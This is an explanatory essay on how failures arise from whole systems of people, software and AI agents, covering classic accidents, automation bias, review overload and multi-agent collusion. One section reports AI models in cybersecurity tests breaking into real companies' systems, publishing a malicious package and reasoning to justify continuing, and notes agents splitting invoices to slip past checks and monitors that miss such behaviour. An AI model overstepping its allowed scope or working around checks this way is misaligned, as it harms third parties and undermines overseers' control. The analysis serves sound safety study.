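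The same reasoning applies to managers and regulators. JPL found that the lander's budget was about half that of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier and already cheap mission. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. Before the landing, more than 50 senior specialists listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of its software reassured them.

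One weakness of this account is that almost any accident looks like inadequate control afterwards. The account is more useful if it can guide decisions beforehand, and Leveson and colleagues give some evidence that it can. When they modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development would make the design much less safe but would shorten the schedule by less than 2% because engineers would have to redo so much work.

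### How far back the causes go

A failure can also seem more discrete than it was because investigators stop at the people closest to it. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The official inquiry's 153-page report referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA, the company that had developed Aegis.

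Ding, a political scientist, traces the mistake to the 1970s. The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators in combat had to work this out by comparing readings from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. The Navy followed a waterfall process, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting that lasted a few hours. By the time crews could try the system, it was too difficult to change.

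Some evidence suggests that the crew also mattered. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. But the frigate didn't have Aegis, so it's unclear whether a better crew or a simpler display explains the difference.

Ding's clearest example of a system-level failure is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and locked their radar on to a third. In the second shootdown, which killed a US Navy pilot, several Patriot radars close together were tracking the same aircraft, and their pulses interfered and produced the track of a missile that did not exist. Each radar could have passed a test alone, and replacing one with another of the same design would not have prevented the error. In other Patriot failures, testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for a type of missile,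 but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

Ding concludes that militaries would have fewer accidents if users helped to shape software from the start. In his positive case, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, an Air Force team that worked closely with users repaired its overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours. The evacuation was a single operation lasting 17 days, and all four of his main cases are American, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often it causes accidents. But they establish that a failure with an exact date can have causes that are decades older and lie in another organisation.

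The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern and also involved a regulator. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots of both flights lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

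Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds, and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected software might cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a correction.

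Each 737 MAX crash was discrete when taken alone, since a working sensor would have saved the flight. But some sensor was bound to fail in a fleet of that size, and certification is meant to ensure that one bad sensor can't bring down an airliner. Boeing and the FAA both did their jobs badly, and investigators found out how, so the case is good evidence that a failure can spread across institutions and still be attributable.

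### Whether organisations can prevent them

Some organisations run hazardous technology for decades with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini drew attention to them in 1991 with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. They and their colleagues called these high-reliability organisations, and argued that Perrow was too pessimistic. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others later identified five habits that members of these organisations share: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. On a carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

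Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits would work as well elsewhere. Researchers chose the organisations because they were safe, so the studies can't show that the habits made them safe. The technology was stable and its users understood it almost completely. Safety also rarely conflicted with other goals, because a carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. The sailor's authority is a special case too, since calling off a landing at sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off.

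Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear command had the discipline, training and backup systems that high-reliability researchers recommend, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan found many near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other airfields. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the launch signal instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

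Here a safety device had created the danger, as Perrow would expect, and Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow better. But somebody stopped the aircraft, and Leveson and her colleagues point out that the same near-misses can be evidence of either luck or effective defences.

That flexibility is a serious problem for Perrow's theory. An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system seems to confirm it, but if there is no accident, a defender can reply that it hasn't happened yet or that the system wasn't very complex after all. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues add that his categories predict poorly, because they class commercial aircraft as dangerous even though the accident rate is very low. They also object that he placed manufacturing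 among the safer systems although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This objection is less fair, since he put chemical plants in the same group as nuclear reactors.

They suggest judging each design by its actual features instead of putting a whole industry in one category. Air traffic control, for example, is less tightly coupled than it looks, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Similarly, Perrow's theory gives no reason to think that every use of AI must end in accidents, because organisations can often choose how much slack to leave, as a company does when it holds its payments overnight.

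### What AI might add

System-level failures are clearly older than AI. But these cases can't show how common such failures were, because researchers study unusually instructive accidents and nobody has counted comparable failures before and after AI arrived. The novelty thesis could still be right if AI makes such failures much more frequent or adds something earlier technologies lacked. There are five main candidates for such a difference.

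Advanced AI differs from earlier technologies in generality mostly by degree, since electricity and ordinary computers also spread into almost every industry. But engineers could write a specification for each computer program, even if they left something out, as they did with Mars Polar Lander. Nobody can write one for a general-purpose model, just as no job description covers everything a new employee will do.

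Opacity looks more like a difference in kind, at least within engineering. Investigators found the probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander without any data from the descent because they could examine the software and work out what it would do with a false signal. Nobody can read a large model's billions of parameters that way. Medicine dealt with similar opacity earlier, when doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, relying on trials and experience instead. That approach is harder to apply to AI because aspirin stayed the same, while developers replace their models every few months.

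AI differs from earlier technologies in speed only by degree. Earlier systems did not always leave people time to deliberate, although the Federation of American Scientists argues that those studied by Perrow and the high-reliability researchers left some. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve had stuck within the first 15 seconds, and a British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute to decide. But AI also speeds up work that used to be slow because people did it, such as reviewing documents or approving purchases. It can therefore turn a loosely coupled organisation into a tightly coupled one without anybody intending to remove the slack.

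Earlier systems could also be spread across several organisations. In 1987 a ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Leveson and colleagues cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine. AI systems may involve many more such parties, in several countries. This particularly weakens the high-reliability remedy, because a navy can train everyone on an aircraft carrier in the same habits, but a company using an outside developer's model has no such authority over the developer.

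Components that pursue goals are the strongest candidate for something new. MCAS had a goal in a limited sense, since it kept pushing the nose down for as long as the sensor indicated too steep an angle, but it had only one method, which Boeing's engineers had chosen. AI agents differ in kind from earlier machines because they can find methods that nobody chose, like the agent that split invoices to get them through the bank's software.

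The contrast is less clear when AI agents are compared with people. Employees have always found unexpected ways round obstacles, and high-reliability researchers even count this as a strength, because experienced workers may need to break a foolish rule to prevent an accident. Leveson and her co-authors reply that workers who ignore procedures have also caused many losses, and that people can often tell only in hindsight whether breaking a rule was the right choice. An agent that works around a check presents the same problem. But officers have some reason to trust the judgement of a sailor on a flight deck, who has trained with the rest of the crew and may die if the improvisation goes wrong, whereas they would need a different reason to trust an agent's.

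## How a system that tests well misbehaves inside a workflow

Organisations with no experience of an AI system's judgement usually rely on its test results. A good score shows how the system handled the test's inputs when nobody depended on the answers. In a workflow, the inputs change, people act on the outputs, and the system itself may be able to act. The Federation of American Scientists counts brittle deployment and automation bias among AI's main risks even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, so a test of the machine alone can't measure it.

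### Inputs that differ from the test

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff to high scores. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

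Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

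Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Changing the alert level would not have improved the 0.63, because that figure doesn't depend on any particular level, but adapting the model to Michigan's own patients might have. If so, the failure was a single fault that the hospital could find by testing the model on its own records. Failures on unfamiliar inputs are a good reason to test locally, but they are weak evidence that sound parts fail in combination.

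The false alarms matter more for that question, because a doctor who gets seven of them for every real case has less time for each patient and may begin to ignore the alerts. A poor model can therefore also make the people around it less effective.

### Ten steps and a reviewer

In many workflows each step depends on the one before. The agent in the accounts department might need ten steps to pay an invoice, from reading the supplier's name to confirming that the money has arrived. If each step goes right 98% of the time when all the earlier ones have gone right, the chance that the whole payment goes right is

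0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82

Suppose an automated workflow handles each payment in 10 steps, and a test of any single step finds 2 errors in 100. If errors at different steps are independent and any one of them makes the payment go wrong, about 18 payments in 100 will go wrong. With 50 steps, about 64 in 100 would.

Now the company adds a reviewer who looks at every payment before it goes out and corrects 80% of the bad ones. That leaves 0.18 × 0.2, or just under 4%, of payments wrong, so 96% go out correctly. To do as well without a reviewer, the agent would have to get each step right 99.6% of the time, making only a fifth as many errors.

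If the reviewer has too much to check and catches only 30% of the bad payments, the share of payments that are still wrong after review rises to 0.18 × 0.7, or about 13%, and the success rate drops to 87%. More than three times as many payments go wrong, even though the agent performs as well as before.

The agent's own speed may overload the reviewer. At 100 payments a day, a careful reviewer lets about 4 bad ones through. If the agent doubles the volume and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30%, about 26 bad payments go out each day, more than six times as many.

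The 82% figure assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected. If all the errors fall on the same few difficult invoices, every step can fail 2% of the time while 98% of invoices go through perfectly. An agent may also notice at step six that it made a mistake at step four. But an early mistake can also make the later steps consistent with it, so that a payment to the wrong supplier looks correct to the reviewer. The arithmetic is similar when several agents pass errors to one another.

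Each bad payment is a discrete failure on its own, because it went wrong at a particular step. The rise from 4% to 13% is system-level, because it would still happen with a different agent that had the same record, or a different reviewer who had the same workload.

### Reviewers who trust the output

Real reviewers can do much worse than 80% even when they have time. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), an analysis of AI incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. ETS, which ran the test, used voice recognition software to find people who had taken it for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious.

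Two members of ETS staff had to agree before a result became invalid. A cheating rate of 97% should have made them doubt the software, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The second reviewer added little protection if both started from the software's answer.

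Experiments support this explanation. In a 2025 trial (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with recommendations from a chatbot. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and the cases were written exercises, but it shows the effect in doctors who had all taken a course on using AI critically.

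A human reviewer can make a good system's results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

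Combining people with AI generally improved performance when the people were better at the task and worsened it when the AI was, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so reviewers may lower accuracy more often than they did then. But a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth employing if, for example, they wrongly change several small payments but stop a disastrous one.

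People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 programming tasks. The 16 programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. A 2026 follow-up by METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, suggested that returning programmers had become faster with newer tools, though with a wide margin of error. The slowdown may well have ended, but a company that judges a workflow by asking its staff could still get a confident wrong answer.

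Hoffmann reports that the usual remedies are unreliable. Explanations of an AI system's output worsened people's biases in some studies, and people who knew more about AI sometimes distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Other reviewers lack time. Driver-assistance software is an extreme case, because it requires the driver to watch for long periods and then take over suddenly. According to Hoffmann, US road safety regulators found many crashes in which the software handed control back less than one second before impact.

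Office workers have more time than that, but AI can use up that time by producing work faster than they can check it. Software companies offer some of the best measurements because their systems record every review. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. By their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's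 output by about 1.46. The rest of the doubling coincided with company-wide changes that they could not attribute to a single cause.

The reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
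| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the additional code got none.

He and colleagues did not find the increase in errors that the worked example would predict here. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and fixes after merging also stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer caught, or the AI may have written good code. Developers can also reverse only the errors that somebody notices, and fewer people were reading the code. Bug fixes per developer rose more than new features did, but the researchers could not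 tell whether the bugs were old or new. The study is strong evidence that AI shifts the load to reviewers, but much weaker evidence that the overload does harm. It covers only one company, with unusually good conditions for using AI.

Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, a share that hardly changed after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to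 below 30%.

Some companies no longer try to keep people in this role. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbids humans from reviewing code. Handing the work to AI reviewers may not relieve overload. In the same study's survey, developers who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

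Work can also pile up after the review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Later stages such as testing may be holding back the additional code, but the figures would look the same if much of it was not worth releasing.

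AI developers have this problem too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, the developer of the Claude models, checks its training environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These reviewers trusted the automated checks too little, so automation bias can't explain their mistake.

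### Outputs that serve another purpose

A test result is valid for the purpose that was tested, but people also use a system's outputs for other purposes, because it is convenient or because they feel obliged to. Amazon's search engine ranks products to help customers find popular and relevant ones. An audit during the coronavirus pandemic found that, for common vaccine terms, it ranked products with false claims above accurate ones. A ranking that may have worked well for selling books was a poor guide to medical information.

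Law and fear can also lead people to rely on an output more than its maker intended. NarxCare, a program for American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not replace them. According to Hoffmann, however, many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients in serious pain struggle to get medicine. A more accurate score might help some of those patients, but it would not make disagreeing with the score any safer for doctors.

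Hoffmann uses the term integration harm for harm caused by putting an AI system in a setting that doesn't suit it, even though the system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it. Starbucks, for example, used software to schedule shifts based on the number of customers it predicted. The schedules saved the company money, but employees could not plan their lives or count on a steady income because their hours changed constantly and at short notice.

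In 2016, Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest anyone. If the detector was accurate, this is a clear system-level failure, because an equally good detector from another company would have taken up just as much of the officers' time. If many of the alerts were false, a better detector would have spared officers some of those trips, and the failure would be at least partly discrete.

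Integration harms occur, but they are not the most common kind on record. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that 89 involved an error, malfunction or bias in the AI itself, more than any other mechanism. But the database relies on news reports, and reporters are more likely to write about a wrongful arrest than an inconvenient work schedule. The sample shows that faulty components still cause a great deal of harm, but it can't establish how often components that work properly cause harm.

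### From a wrong sentence to a wrong action

If a model misreads a supplier's account number while drafting a payment, a clerk may notice before the payment is sent. If an agent with access to the bank makes the same mistake, the money goes to the wrong account before anyone can check. A test of how well the model reads account numbers would give the same score in both cases, because tool access changes the consequences of an error but not how often it occurs.

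Access to tools also gives an agent more ways around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data for which the owner required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than four others it disclosed between July and September.

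### Four tests on the real internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it could carry out a cyberattack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. Claude was also not told which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

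Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. Each incident involved a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it broke into that company's systems, and it obtained several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise.
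- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious program in PyPI, a public library of software, so that its fictional target would install it. PyPI removed the program within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Through one of them the model got into a security company's live database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

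In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. Two of the three organisations in the July report had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

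### A faulty set-up or a misaligned model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). There was a good case for this. The exercise required the model to attack something, the instructions described its surroundings incorrectly, and realistic details are normal in such simulations. Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as planned.

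The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures, because the same partner built all four exercises. The shared supplier explains why the internet was open, but not why the models reacted so differently once they reached it. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

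By September Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It admitted that its first assessment had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The evidence about Mythos 5 is the most detailed. When Anthropic showed the model the incident's evidence one piece at a time, the model judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious program, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11% without the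 stronger signs, but it went ahead about as often.

The AI dropped its plan to publish the program only when told flatly that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This weakness is serious in long workflows like the original runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a test of a few steps could easily have missed it.

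In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about these rates because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

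Anthropic's final conclusion was that the configuration error was the immediate cause, and that it exposed a second failure, the models' misaligned behaviour, which testing before release had not revealed. This conclusion combines the two readings and is more convincing than either alone. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, and a more cautious model would probably have prevented at least the worst one. Anthropic was investigating itself, but its second account is less favourable to its models than the first, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

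These were discrete failures by the replacement test, since repairing either the network or the model would probably have prevented them. They support a weaker version of the thesis, in which a component has a hidden fault that appears only in certain surroundings. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour by testing the model alone, but it expects its tests still have other gaps.

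Such a fault is hard to spot from test scores. Anthropic, for example, trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that choice a mistake.

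Another layer of checking would have helped in some cases. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. An AI monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed those claims.

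## How several AI agents produce failures that none produces alone

Anthropic could reproduce its models' misbehaviour by testing each model alone. This is harder when several agents work side by side, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others. An agent can pass all its developer's tests and still contribute to a failure that requires at least two agents.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

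*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts these failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they get in each other's way. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another.

Agents can miscoordinate because they trust each other's work too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated a probability in stages. An early stage passed thin evidence to the later ones, which didn't check whether it had any substance, and the team gave a confident answer. In another case, the agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

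In a hypothetical example of conflict, a port has 20 loading slots a day and two haulage firms need 10 each. Cancelling is free, so each firm's agent books as many slots as it can in case the other takes them. One agent gets 15 and the other gets 5. The first cancels its five spare slots too late for anyone else to use them, so they go unused even though the second firm has five lorries that needed them. A test with only one firm would have missed this failure, because its agent would have reliably got the slots it needed.

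As an example of collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and her co-authors found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both used the software. A test at one station would have found nothing wrong, so the failure was system-level. The economists had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, but the evidence comes from a real market rather than a laboratory.

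Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that such collusion comes from agents pursuing their goals successfully, not from a defect in any of them, and that audits of single agents can't detect it. They cite experiments in which agents built on language models divided up a market without being told to. This is a good argument for testing agents in groups, where the collusion would often be visible. Pierucci and colleagues also consider it possible that agents could hide signals to each other in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions, which would make the collusion harder to see.

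### Herding and collusion in a smart grid

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario of failures among AI agents in a smart grid, an electricity network where software helps to trade power and balance supply with demand. The patterns it identifies include herding, in which trading agents all move the same way and make the market volatile, and tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without an agreement.

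Agents can herd even when each one is well designed. In a hypothetical network, 10,000 homes each have a battery run by an agent that sells 5 kilowatts when the price of power is high and buys 5 kilowatts when it is low. One battery has no noticeable effect on the price. But when the price rises, all the agents sell and add 50 megawatts, which pushes the price down. Then they all start buying, so the network has to absorb a swing of 100 megawatts, and the price rises sharply again. As in the Flash Crash, replacing one of the programs would barely change the outcome.

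Tacit collusion can develop through trial and error. Suppose two power companies' agents each earn $10,000 a day while both charge a high price. An agent that undercuts the other earns $15,000 that day, but its competitor matches the lower price the next day, and both then earn $6,000 a day. After three days, the agent that cut its price has made $27,000 instead of $30,000. Both agents can therefore learn to keep their prices high without communicating, and customers keep paying too much.

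The scenarios of Darius and colleagues are exploratory, so they show how such failures could arise but not how often. Network operators could prevent some of these failures quite cheaply. If each battery waited a random number of minutes before reacting to a price, the swings would be much smaller. But someone has to think of the delay and have the authority to impose it on 10,000 homes.

### The arithmetic of cascades

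Some failures also spread from one agent to the next. How far they go depends largely on *m*, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. The first failure triggers *m* others, these trigger *m*² more between them, and so on. If *m* stays constant and is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

The expected total is 2 if *m* is 0.5 and 10 if *m* is 0.9. The sum has no finite limit if *m* is 1, and a cascade can keep growing if *m* is above 1, until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

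Small reductions in *m* therefore matter most when *m* is close to 1. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the expected total from 10 to 5, whereas reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 only cuts the total from 2 to about 1.7. The total also varies widely around its average. If the number of failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for chance events, about 41% of first failures trigger nothing when *m* is 0.9. A minority of long chains raises the average to 10, and a short test could easily miss them.

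*From Spark to Fire* (2026) breaks this number down into things that designers can change. According to its model, an error in a team of agents grows at first if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from an agent whose messages it reads, *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected, and *δ* is the rate at which agents correct errors. If every agent reads four others, *ρ* is 4. With a *β* of 0.1, each error then produces 0.4 new ones per round of messages. If agents correct half of their errors each round, an error lasts two rounds on average. It therefore causes an average of 0.8 new errors before it is corrected, which is the value of *m*, and the expected total is 5 errors, including the first. If agents correct only 30%, an error lasts more than three rounds on average, *m* is about 1.3, and the expected number of errors keeps growing.

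Designers can lower *m* by adding checks, leaving more time between steps, or letting fewer agents read each message, but cutting too many connections can make the system perform worse. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a 2026 paper on error propagation, reviews earlier experiments in which moderately sparse communication worked best because it limited errors but still let useful information through. In other experiments it reviews, hierarchical teams coped better with faulty members than teams of equals did.

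The same paper explains why adding agents doesn't automatically provide a second opinion. In most teams, the agents work on different parts of a task, so the result is right only if every part is. One agent can catch another's mistake only if both do the same part or one checks the other's work.

### Experiments on teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why teams of agents often do little better than single agents. They analysed 150 records of teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the results. Annotators mostly agreed on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The conference version expands the collection to more than 1,000 annotated records from seven software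 frameworks for building such teams.

A single agent can also produce some of these failures, such as repeating a finished step or losing track of the conversation. The taxonomy is therefore a good list of what goes wrong in teams, but it doesn't measure how much goes wrong because agents work in teams. Measuring that requires giving the same tasks to single agents.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in all. Each team had the same total budget of text to read and write as a single agent.

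| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents whose answers are joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the records of each run, of how much additional work a team's errors caused. It does not mean that teams failed 17.2 times as often as single agents. Single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, their estimate of additional work did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

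In the worst structure, the agents never communicated, so they couldn't mislead each other, but nobody checked their work either. Failures that require several agents, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred at rates of 1.8% under a coordinator, 3.2% in debates and 12.4% in the most complicated structure. These rates are much less dramatic than the 17.2 figure, but they are better evidence that several agents can produce failures that none produces alone.

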